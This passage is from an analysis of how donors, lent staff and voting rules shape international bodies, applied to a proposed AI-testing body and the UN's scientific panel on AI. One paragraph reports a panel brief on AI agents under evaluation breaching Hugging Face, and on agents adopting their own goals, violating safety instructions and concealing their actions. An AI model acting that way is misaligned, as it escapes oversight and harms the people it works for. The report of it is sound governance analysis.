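Pooled funds are a compromise for donors that will not give up all control. They were little used in 2017, when 91 per cent of earmarked contributions to UN development work went to projects of a single organisation and only 6 per cent to funds shared between organisations. A donor can still keep control by supplying most of a pool's money or by creating a narrow section within it. Limiting each donor's share would help, as would denying donors a majority on the steering committee. WHO has also used a pool of unrestricted money to fill gaps in neglected programmes, which is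 closer to what members need. But unrestricted gifts were less than 4 per cent of its final budget in 2020–21, too little to correct a large imbalance.

The UN Environment Programme tried to persuade more states to give. In 2002 its members adopted a voluntary scale of contributions, based on the UN scale of assessments and with the same 22 per cent ceiling. The programme reported that more states contributed during the trial period and that most paid close to the suggested amount or more. The inspectors recommended that other UN funds copy the scale. By 2022, however, fewer than a quarter of states paid in full. The scale also applied only to the programme's core fund. Donors kept setting up separate trust funds, whose spending diverged from the priorities members had set. When the UN refugee agency proposed a similar scale for 30 per cent of its budget, the General Assembly reaffirmed that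 contributions were voluntary and did not take up the idea.

Overhead charges make donors pay for the administrative work that earmarked grants create. If that work costs 12 per cent of the grant and the donor pays only 7 per cent, core funding has to cover the rest. On the invented body's $50 million of earmarked money, the shortfall would be $2.5 million a year, or 5 per cent of its core funding. Members would be spending that money on donors' priorities without having voted to do so. The inspectors found that most UN organisations subsidised earmarked work this way and that competition for grants pushed the charges down. A donor can threaten to take its project to a cheaper organisation. A charter that requires full cost recovery makes it easier for the secretariat to refuse a discount, though the body may then lose the grant.

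Publication makes the other rules easier to enforce. WHO publishes the amount each contributor gives every year, and the chair of its oversight committee has called WHO one of the most transparent organisations he had worked with. But Iwunna and colleagues found the figures difficult to assemble and interpret, and the amounts do not show what a donor has asked for. The secretariat should publish the full agreement, including the purpose, conditions and payment dates, before it spends the money. A donor might put awkward conditions in a private letter, which the charter could discourage by making unpublished conditions void. The secretariat would then have to ignore the letter, although it might still fear losing the donor's next gift.

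### A cap on each donor's share of income

None of these rules directly limits how much one donor gives. Suppose the members of the invented body decide that no donor may supply more than 20 per cent of total income. State A provides $38.8 million, of which $8.8 million is dues. It might seem that the body could keep $20 million of this, but refusing the rest would reduce total income to $81.2 million, and State A would still supply 25 per cent. If the other members continue to give $61.2 million and the cap is c, the most that State A can provide is:

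maximum = 61.2 × c ÷ (1 − c)

| Cap on total income | State A's maximum, $ million | Of which gifts | Gifts refused | Body's new income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 87.4 |
| 25% | 20.4 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 81.6 |
| 20% | 15.3 | 6.5 | 23.5 | 76.5 |

A 20 per cent cap would thus cost the body almost a quarter of its income. The other members would have to give 31 per cent more to bring its income back to $100 million without breaking the cap. If the body refused State A's earmarked money first, the earmarked share of its income would fall from 50 to 35 per cent.

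The cap protects the body less than these figures suggest. If State A leaves, the body has $61.2 million with or without a cap. The cap prevents it from hiring people and starting programmes that it would then have to end. It could get much of the same protection by spending the extra money only on things that create no lasting commitments, such as equipment. The stronger argument for a cap is that it reduces the donor's influence. The body can resist a threat to withdraw 20 per cent of its income more easily than a threat to withdraw 39 per cent, and staff have less reason to anticipate the donor's wishes.

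A donor could evade the cap by giving through others. The Gates Foundation funds WHO directly and also funds Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which gives to WHO. Governments likewise finance UN agencies that pass money on. Iwunna and colleagues did not try to trace these indirect contributions because doing so would have required a forensic analysis. A cap should therefore count a state's ministries, public companies and development agencies as one donor, and intermediaries should have to disclose whose money they are passing on. Averaging contributions over three years would prevent a single large emergency gift from breaching the cap. It would be difficult to stop a friendly state from giving at the donor's request.

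### Computing power, model access and lent staff

A body that assesses AI systems needs specialised computers, access to those systems, and staff who understand them. The states and companies it assesses have much of this, and some may offer it free of charge. A cap on money does not limit this dependence, even if everyone complies.

Suppose State A accepts the 20 per cent cap and gives the invented body $15.3 million, but also lends it the data centre worth $20 million a year. State A then supplies 37 per cent of the body's total resources. The members could count in-kind contributions towards the cap, but they would have to agree on how to value them. For example, a company might donate computing time that it would sell for $20 million but that costs it $8 million to provide. Valuing the donation at $8 million would make the company look like a modest donor, but valuing it at $20 million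 would credit the company with more than it spent.

A body's dependence on a contribution comes from how hard it is to replace, which even an accurate price would not measure. A body that loses $5 million in cash can ask other donors for it, but if a developer withdraws access to its newest model, no other donor can supply that model and the tests stop the same day. That access might be worth only $200,000 at the price ordinary customers pay, or 0.2 per cent of the body's income. Evaluators may also need access that the company does not sell, such as to a version without its usual safeguards, which has no market price.

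If the body tests a company's model on that company's machines, the company may also be able to see which tests the body runs and prepare its next model for them. Lent engineers bring knowledge that the body could not easily buy, but they may know their employer's commercial plans and expect to return. The inspectors reported that UN organisations valued lent staff highly for their technical skills, but they were describing bodies such as the UN's industrial development agency, which do not judge the lender's products. WHO's refusal of staff from companies is the better policy for a body that tests AI systems, although it would make recruitment slower and more expensive.

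Who owns donated computing resources matters as much as their value. A donor that gives computers outright has little control over them afterwards, although the body may still need its software and spare parts. If the donor instead gives credits for use of its own data centre, it keeps the machines and can change the terms. The body could therefore accept equipment more readily than credits, use at least two suppliers for essential work, and never test a model on its developer's machines. Contracts should require enough notice of withdrawal for the body to move its work elsewhere.

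Access to models should be mandatory rather than a voluntary contribution. If member states commit in the charter to requiring it from developers in their territory, a company cannot use access as leverage, though a state still could. For any other in-kind contribution, the secretariat could publish which tasks depend on it and how long it would take to replace. Members could judge their exposure better from this information than from a dollar value.

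### The proposed Global Fund on AI

Plans for UN funding of AI have so far relied on voluntary contributions, including in-kind ones. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, member states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity in consultation with potential contributors. The request therefore did not cover dues, and it gave potential donors a role in the design before any fund existed.

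The United Nations Secretary-General's July 2025 report, A/79/966, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity to acquire basic skills, computing power, data and models over two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms could also donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. On transactions of $1 trillion a year, this would raise $100 million to $500 million annually, but the platforms could stop donating at any time.

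Donors would sit on the fund's steering committee with UN agencies and other stakeholders, including representatives of the recipients. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and smaller donors and civil society would have a separate advisory group. These are useful checks, but the proposal does not specify how the committee would vote, nor does it limit any donor's share. The fund would publish contributions and decisions but report its spending only as a total, so an outsider might see who gave and which projects were funded without being able to trace a donor's money to a project.

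The report also considers AI development bonds, modelled on those that finance Gavi. Donors would make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors would provide the money at once and be repaid from the pledges. This would reduce donors' leverage, because a government that has signed cannot easily threaten to stop paying. But most donors avoid such commitments. In the early 2000s, only 22 per cent of donors pledging to UNICEF committed money for more than one year. Bonds would also suit building a data centre better than paying salaries, because the body would spend the money early and have none left for later years.

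For in-kind contributions, the report proposes a service that would match offers with countries' needs. Companies could provide computing credits or training at a discount or without profit in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". Recipients would have to request the help, and it would have to fit their national AI strategies. This would still be a commercial exchange rather than a gift. If the same body also advised those countries on which AI systems were safe to buy, it would be helping companies find customers while judging their products, so a charter should keep the two functions separate.

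The fund remains a proposal. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which his *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* described as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. In late November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as something he had proposed, and he leaves office at the end of December. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at a summit in Barbados in November made a related proposal that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of processors. How much control the donors kept would depend largely on who owned the processors.

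Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that a fund of this kind could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. McNeil points out that even a data centre built by a domestic firm may rely on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the fund got its computing power, models and training from large companies, recipients would gain access to AI but still depend on those companies. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that countries using foreign models and infrastructure may lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

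McNeil is right about the risk, but the objection applies to more than gifts, because a fund that raised all its money in cash would probably still buy much of its computing power from the same companies. Cash would, however, let a country compare suppliers, negotiate terms and change its mind, whereas a donated package usually comes from one company and trains people to use that company's products. For a country with no AI capacity, the realistic alternative to a donated package may be nothing. In that case, it would make sense to accept the package if the country can move its data and work to another supplier when the donation ends and the fund sets aside cash for the move.

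## Choosing experts and senior staff

Limits on gifts don't control who runs a body or who advises it. At ICAO, governments and companies gained cheap access to the drafting of standards by nominating experts and lending staff. A charter therefore needs separate rules for appointing both the secretariat and the outside experts whose findings members may treat as neutral.

### How a funder can affect appointments

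Some of the link between money and posts is official. Article 101 of the UN Charter makes competence and integrity the main criteria for hiring staff, with due regard for recruiting from many regions. But under weights that the General Assembly adopted in 1987, a member's target share of certain professional posts depends 55 per cent on its share of the dues, 40 per cent on membership, which counts equally for all, and 5 per cent on population. For a state that pays 22 per cent of the dues and has 4 per cent of the world's population, the target is about 12.5 per cent of the posts:

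0.55 × 22 + 0.40 × (100 ÷ 193) + 0.05 × 4 ≈ 12.5

A very small state that pays the minimum has a target of 0.2 per cent of posts. The largest payer's target is therefore only about 60 times the smallest payer's, a much narrower gap than the one between their dues. States do not always reach their targets, and China and Japan have long had fewer staff than the formula implies. Because the members agreed to the formula, a state that presses to reach its target is not exerting undue influence.

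Bargaining matters more for senior posts. In 1992 the UN General Assembly resolved that no state should monopolise a senior post and that, as a general rule, a post should not pass between nationals of the same state. Yet Americans ran UNICEF without a break from 1947 into the 2020s, and six Britons in a row have headed the UN's humanitarian office since 2007. Both countries have been large donors in those fields. The Secretary-General makes these appointments, so a government that wants a post for one of its nationals has to persuade only one person, whose organisation also needs that government's money.

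When senior posts are filled by election, governments have a reason to campaign for their candidates. Before members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization elected a Chinese director-general in 2019, newspapers reported that China had cancelled a debt owed by Cameroon not long before Cameroon's candidate withdrew. The timing looks suspicious, but China has forgiven other African debts with no election in view, and nobody has published an agreement linking the two events. A ban on trading favours for votes would be hard to enforce because such trades are hard to prove.

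Donor governments also pay for junior posts through the Junior Professional Officer scheme, which dates from 1961. Each sponsor pays a young official's salary for two or three years, and most choose their own nationals. A few, including the Netherlands, also sponsor people from poorer countries. These officers decide little, but those who apply to stay on have experience that outside candidates lack. A rich state can thus increase the number of its nationals among the career staff without winning a vote or instructing anyone.

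Novosad and Werker (2019), in *Who Runs the International System?*, recorded the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies, above all the Nordic countries, were the most overrepresented. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted more senior posts, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the competence and integrity of countries' candidates. Countries that held many posts tended to keep them, although the American position weakened. The Nordic countries are generous donors, but they are also active in diplomacy and have well-educated officials, so the results cannot isolate the effect of money or show how many posts another $10 million would bring.

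Contributions and posts are more directly linked in peacekeeping. *Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping* (Oksamytna, Bove and Lundgren, 2021) covers more than 200 civilian and military leaders of 24 missions between 1990 and 2017. Military commanders tended to come from countries that had long supplied many troops, and civilian heads from countries with institutional power at the UN. A state that risks its soldiers' lives has a fair claim to a say in who commands them. In an AI body, a state that lends a data centre might similarly expect to name the director of testing. That is harder to defend if the director will test that state's own companies.

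Elections do not remove the advantage of powerful states. *Mediating Power?* (Heinzel, 2022) examined the heads of 69 international bureaucracies between 1970 and 2017 and found that powerful countries were more successful where members chose the head by majority vote. Limiting the head to a single term of perhaps six or seven years would probably reduce a funder's influence over the post more than changing the voting method, because the head would not need any funder's support for a second term.

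### Staff lent free of charge

UN peacekeeping expanded quickly in the early 1990s, but member states did not want to pay for a larger headquarters, so they lent officers instead. At the peak, the peacekeeping department had more than a hundred military officers on loan at no charge, mostly from rich countries. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also initially relied on borrowed American lawyers and investigators.

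Poorer states objected. They could not afford to keep officers in New York, so they had little part in planning missions to which many of them sent troops. The loans also bypassed the UN's recruitment procedures and its rules on geographical balance. The officers still depended on their governments for promotion, which was hard to reconcile with the Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments. Lending states replied that the UN needed the expertise at once and had no money to hire it.

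In September 1997 the General Assembly allowed free loans of staff only for very specialised skills that the UN did not have and for urgent, temporary needs. By early 1999 the secretariat had ended the peacekeeping loans. The department lost experienced people, and members had to pay for replacements through their peacekeeping dues. That cost is the main reason such a rule is hard to adopt, but it also makes the rule effective, because members then control the posts through the budget.

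An AI body would face much the same pressure. Its charter could copy the two exceptions of 1997 and add an expiry date, so that an urgent loan of staff ends after 12 months unless the board renews it. Staff on loan should also not work in the office that handles nominations and declarations of interests.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research, and it became the usual model for scientific advice to states. Its member governments elect the chair and a bureau of leading scientists. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects from the nominees. Tony Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments also help define the questions and review the drafts, while the experts remain responsible for assessing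 the evidence. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

The best-known dispute over an IPCC appointment concerned Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who became chair in 1997. In February 2001, a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The Bush administration later supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri defeated Watson in April 2002 by 76 votes to 49, with seven for a third candidate. Three days later, members of the chemical weapons agency removed its head, José Bustani, under American pressure.

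The memo is strong evidence that an oil company wanted Watson to go, but weaker evidence that the company or the United States decided the result. Many developing countries wanted a chair from a developing country and had reason to vote for Pachauri whatever the United States thought. The United States supported Pachauri openly, and the members chose him by the agreed procedure. If there was undue influence, it was more likely in the company's access to the White House than in the IPCC's vote. The IPCC also did not weaken its conclusions after the change. In 2001 it judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007, under Pachauri, it judged this very likely.

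The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review prompted by errors in its fourth assessment. The policy covers current interests that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A firm scientific opinion is not a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it. A rule against such opinions would exclude most experts. Authors and officials disclose their interests on confidential forms, which a committee reviews. Confidentiality probably makes people more candid, but it means outsiders have to trust the committee.

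The IPCC pays for its work from a voluntary trust fund, most of which goes towards the attendance of people from developing countries and economies in transition. The IPCC (2026) reported preliminary 2025 figures of 3.8 million Swiss francs in income and 6.9 million in spending. It calculated what its four-year programme would need under three spending plans, starting from reserves of 14.7 million francs.

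| Spending plan, 2026–29 | Cost, million francs | Rise in income needed to cover it | Reserves if income stays at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings in person, as budgeted | 32.9 | 116% | Gone by the end of 2028 |
| Many meetings online, fewer activities | 26.2 | 72% | 3.7 million at the end of 2029 |
| All meetings online, no translation | 17.4 | 14% | 12.5 million at the end of 2029 |

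The United States was for many years the fund's largest donor. It stopped paying in 2017, resumed under President Biden, and announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC. Its departure cannot explain the whole deficit, because spending had already exceeded income in 2024. The American government also paid for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions, until it cancelled the contract in early 2025. Those staff help organise the authors' work and the review of drafts, so losing this funding affected the assessment more directly than losing a similar sum from the trust fund would have.

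A shortage of money also affects who takes part, even if no donor asks for that result. The cheapest plan keeps the IPCC solvent but ends translation and moves every meeting online, which is likely to disadvantage experts who have poor internet connections or work in other languages. Drafters who want experts from poorer countries to take part should have the institution pay for their travel from dues, which the members control.

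### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two groups agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

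The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote as resolution 79/325, sets out how members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are chosen. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. The list may include no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep the disclosure up to date if appointed.

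The resolution requires panel members to make disclosures but does not require these to be published. It also assigns no one to review them or decide when a member must stand aside. It does call for voluntary contributions to the panel to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", so the rule for donors is stricter than the rule for members' own finances.

In five weeks, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have more than one member, with two each. The panel's membership is far less concentrated by country than the UN's dues are.

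The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists at least 11 people with posts at American universities or technology companies, but counts only two of them as American. Four of the 11 work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and count towards Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy respectively under the nationality rule. The limit on affiliations is two members per employer, which Princeton and ETH Zurich have already reached. Because it applies to each employer separately, 20 AI companies could in theory fill all 40 seats without breaking it. Drafters who are worried about an industry's influence therefore need a limit on the industry as a whole.

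In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel, which it called "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 states did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies voted in favour. The UN's largest contributor therefore could not stop the panel or choose its members.

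Ukraine abstained, saying the Russian nominee's close links to Russian institutions and management post at a leading state-owned bank were a potential conflict of interest. The panel's list describes him as a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so members could not reject one without opposing the rest. A single vote protects the list from bargaining over individuals, but it makes an earlier, independent check of the candidates' interests more important.

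### Who pays for the panel

Resolution 79/325 asks the Secretary-General to provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", which means that members approved no new money. At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked Guterres how the UN could support the panel when it expected to run out of cash by July. He replied that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest, and that member states should pay their dues.

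The panel therefore depends on staff from existing UN offices and on gifts. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunication and cultural agencies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office the task and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN bodies, partly because those bodies compete for mandates and money. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the secretariat's role as enabling and says the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

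The preliminary report of July 2026 names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in the American online magazine Tech Policy Press, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the report for not stating the amounts, any conditions, or how much of the support was money and how much was in kind. The report also omits the members' declarations of interests. Without the amounts, readers cannot calculate the largest donor's share, which is the simplest measure of dependence.

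Spain's role shows why the missing details matter. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on resolution 79/325. On the day of the appointments, Spain offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April. In the UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, credits that meeting with setting the report's structure and scope, and asks governments to pay for more meetings. This need for money gives the panel a reason to avoid displeasing governments that might provide it. Hosting scientists is not improper, however, and the donor states' share of the panel is hardly excessive. Four of the 40 members come from the three donor states, while China and the United States have two each without being named donors.

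The resolution also invites contributions from the private sector and does not exclude AI companies, so a developer could help fund the panel that assesses its products, as long as the gift was made public. WHO's restrictions on money from companies would be a better starting point.

Dues would remove most of this dependence at little cost. If the panel needed as much as the IPCC's trust fund spent in 2025, that would equal about 0.25 per cent of the UN's regular budget. The obstacle is political, because the Assembly adopts that budget by consensus and the United States opposes the panel.

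### Funding ties and altered findings

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation of the panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This makes it harder to defend keeping the members' declarations private. Either the UN knew of the conflicts beforehand and could have published them with an account of how it was managing them, or it did not know and the disclosure rule had failed.

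A conflict of interest gives a person a reason to change a finding, but showing that they did so requires other evidence, such as a draft that a member weakened against the working group's view, or a pattern of lenient conclusions about companies linked to a donor. Tucker and colleagues made the same distinction in July, when they wrote that the missing information about donors was "not evidence of capture".

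Four days before the Byline Times article, the panel had published its first thematic brief, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) drew the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. These findings are uncomfortable for OpenAI, so they are evidence against the idea that funding ties had made the panel lenient towards it. But one brief cannot settle the matter, especially when the incident was already public.

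Influence might also affect the choice of subjects, which is harder to detect. Tucker and colleagues object that the preliminary report gives far more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They connect this emphasis to the research interests of prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt. A donor with the same interests might have supported those researchers for years without asking for anything. A match between the donor's priorities and the panel's would therefore not be evidence of influence. The evidence may also justify the emphasis, so it would be wrong to assume that it is a bias.

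Companies can also influence the panel through the evidence it uses, because it reviews existing research and they pay for much of the research on AI. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. Replacing every member who has a company post would not change this reliance. Marking which findings rest on developers' own tests would at least let readers discount them.

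The panel's working methods offer some protection. Bengio told the Assembly in June that members had chosen among seven working groups, that everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and that the facilitators had no extra say. A member who wanted to soften a passage would therefore have had to do so in front of colleagues from dozens of countries. But the panel has not published records of its deliberations, so only the members can confirm what happened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point, but does not identify the points of disagreement. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told governments that the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Working by consensus makes it easier for one conflicted member to keep a claim out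 of the report, even though it makes inserting one difficult.

The International AI Safety Report may offer a comparison, since it covers similar ground with different funding. The British government created it after hosting an AI summit in 2023 and has continued to support it. The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had a government secretariat in the UK's AI Safety Institute. Governments nominated an advisory panel country by country. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* includes officials such as Canada's chief science adviser and France's national coordinator for AI.

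The British-backed report began with a more concentrated structure than the UN panel has, since one government supplied its secretariat and chose its host, though this dependence was easy to see. Comparing the two projects is a weak test of whether donors altered the UN panel's findings. Bengio leads both, and both review much of the same research, so agreement between them would show little. A clear divergence on a subject that mattered to one project's funders would be more informative, and worth tracing through the drafts.

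### Testing the proposed remedies

Four months before the Assembly created the panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that a council of 40 member states approve both a committee of 15 to 20 experts and the committee's annual report. This design falls between the IPCC's and the one the Assembly adopted.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | Proposal by Morse and colleagues |
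|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects experts | An elected bureau, from nominees | The Secretary-General; the Assembly appoints | The Secretary-General; a council of states approves |
| Industry employees | Allowed | Allowed, up to two per employer | Barred from the committee; up to three in each working group |
| Governments' control of the text | They approve the summary line by line | None | The council can amend it by a two-thirds vote |

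The proposal would bar from the expert committee current employees of governments or companies, and anyone who earns significant consulting fees from either. Applied to the UN panel, this rule would exclude at least seven of the 40 members: the four at large American companies, the Sberbank director, and two who hold senior posts at companies they run or helped to found. People would probably dispute whether it also excludes others, such as a research director at Australia's national science agency. The seven could still serve in the proposal's four working groups, which have room for 12 people with ties to industry. This is a sensible compromise because company researchers could contribute knowledge of advanced models that outsiders lack, without controlling the final report.

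But the definition allows former employees to serve and doesn't mention shares, so someone who left a company last month with a large shareholding could qualify. It also doesn't cover a researcher whose laboratory depends on grants from an investor in AI companies. Byline Times alleged a similar tie, which the rule might well have missed. A better test would cover shares, grants and employment over the past three years, and would treat an investor and its foundation as one.

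The council carries a greater risk. A funder would struggle to win the 27 of its 40 votes needed to change the experts' text. But the council would also approve the final report by two-thirds, so 14 states could block it, and experts who knew this might soften the draft in advance. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence in exchange for reports that governments will use, and they cite ICAO's Council, which appoints its expert commission, as a precedent. But ICAO's experts draft technical standards that states need for air travel, whereas governments have less need for a report that criticises their companies and more reason to block it. The proposal would also let states add a dissenting footnote, which would allow them to object without giving them a veto over the text.

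Oweke relies more on procedure. He thinks the panel can be legitimate if it is open about how it sets its working methods, can show that it makes and applies those decisions independently, and represents diverse perspectives. Its scientific credibility depends on rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. But the resolution did not set the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides on the rules and a bureau applies them. The AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must do both. Britain had already asked the members in February to agree on procedures and publish them.

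Bengio's account to the Assembly in June partly met these conditions by describing how the panel had divided the work and handled drafts, but it did not explain how the panel manages conflicts of interest or what happens when members disagree. Openness also depends on the goodwill of the people it is meant to check, so Oweke's conditions would be more useful as duties in a charter. The charter would set a date by which the panel must publish its rules and a consequence if it does not, such as the Assembly declining to receive its next report.

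Tucker and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They recommend publishing each member's interests and the amounts and conditions of all donations, and creating a standing committee that can require members to stand aside. They cite the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. Publication will deter some good candidates, but the panel had 2,600 applicants for 40 places and could do without a few of them. Tucker and colleagues listed their own grants and noted that Dignum had sat on the UN advisory group that first proposed the panel. The magazine disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network.

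They also want a firewall between the scientists and the UN's digital office, and a common pool for donors' money so that no government's contribution supports a particular output. A pool would help with earmarks, but with only four donors the panel could still suffer badly if one left. Whoever runs the standing committee should not report to the office that raises the money. Otherwise an official might have to tell a donor that an expert it has supported must leave the room, and also ask that donor for next year's contribution.

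The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Assembly may revise the panel's terms during a review at the session that begins in September 2027. All 40 appointments end on the same day in February 2029, so one Secretary-General could replace the entire panel. Staggering the terms so that a third of the seats open each year would require a funder who wanted a friendlier panel to get its way in several rounds of appointments instead of one.

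## Allotting votes and control of the budget

In most intergovernmental bodies, members vote on the budget that pays for experts and staff, so a large contributor's formal power depends on how the charter allots votes. Some charters give votes in return for contributions, some set dues according to votes, and others keep votes and contributions separate.

### How charters relate votes to payment

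In the UN General Assembly, each member has one vote on the budget regardless of how much it pays, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. This protects small members but lets a majority spend money that comes mostly from other states.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, ties votes to money. Each member contributes a quota that depends mainly on the size of its economy. All members get the same small number of basic votes, plus additional votes that rise with their quotas. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the total, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent. A quota is closer to a deposit than to dues, since the IMF lends it out and the member keeps a claim on it. This makes votes based on quotas easier to defend than votes based on gifts.

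Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites, gave each member votes equal to its percentage share of the construction costs. The founding treaty of 1964, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. But fourteen matters, including budgets and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more, so the United States could block these decisions but needed other members' support to pass them.

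The margin of 12.5 votes was either carefully chosen or very lucky. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members had not agreed on a budget item, contract or launch within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, which those three allies could meet without Europe. Britain, with 8.4 votes, could not quite meet it alone.

The 1949 wheat agreement reversed the link by basing dues on votes. According to the text in the Australian Parliament's *International Wheat Agreement Act 1949* (1949), exporting countries promised to sell fixed quantities of wheat within a price range, and importing countries promised to buy them. Each group had 1,000 votes, which its members shared in proportion to the quantities they had promised. Canada had about 445 of the exporters' votes and the United States 368, while Britain had 388 of the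 importers' votes. The finance article, available in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, made each country's contribution proportionate to its votes, so Canada paid about 22 per cent of the budget and the United States 18 per cent. A government could therefore gain votes only by promising to trade more wheat, not by offering more money.

Most decisions needed a simple majority of all 2,000 votes, and Canada, Britain and the United States had about 1,200 between them. The agreement's modern successor, the *Grains Trade Convention, 1995* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019), limits such dominance by requiring separate majorities of exporters and importers for ordinary decisions and allowing no member more than 333 of the 1,000 votes in either group. Dues are still based on a list of votes without that limit, on which the European Community originally had 443, so a large trader pays dues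 on more votes than it can cast.

The Global Green Growth Institute, which advises governments on environmentally sustainable growth, reserves council seats for large contributors instead of giving them extra votes. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, opened for signature in 2012. A state becomes a contributing member by giving at least $15 million in core funding over three years, or $10 million over the first two. The assembly elects five contributing members and five other members to a council of up to 17, on which South Korea, the host state, has a permanent seat. A state that gives $100 million has the same single vote as one that gives $15 million, and earmarked gifts do not count towards the threshold. Drafters of the rules for a global AI institution could copy both provisions.

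The institute also uses a double majority. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of the contributing members and a majority of the others. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly requires a two-thirds majority overall that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. At the Global Environment Facility, a decision put to a formal vote needs the support of 60 per cent of participating countries and of countries that supplied 60 per cent of contributions. The facility's largest donor can therefore increase its power to block decisions by giving more, whereas the ozone fund's largest donor has the same voting weight as any other developed country.

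### A contested vote under three rules

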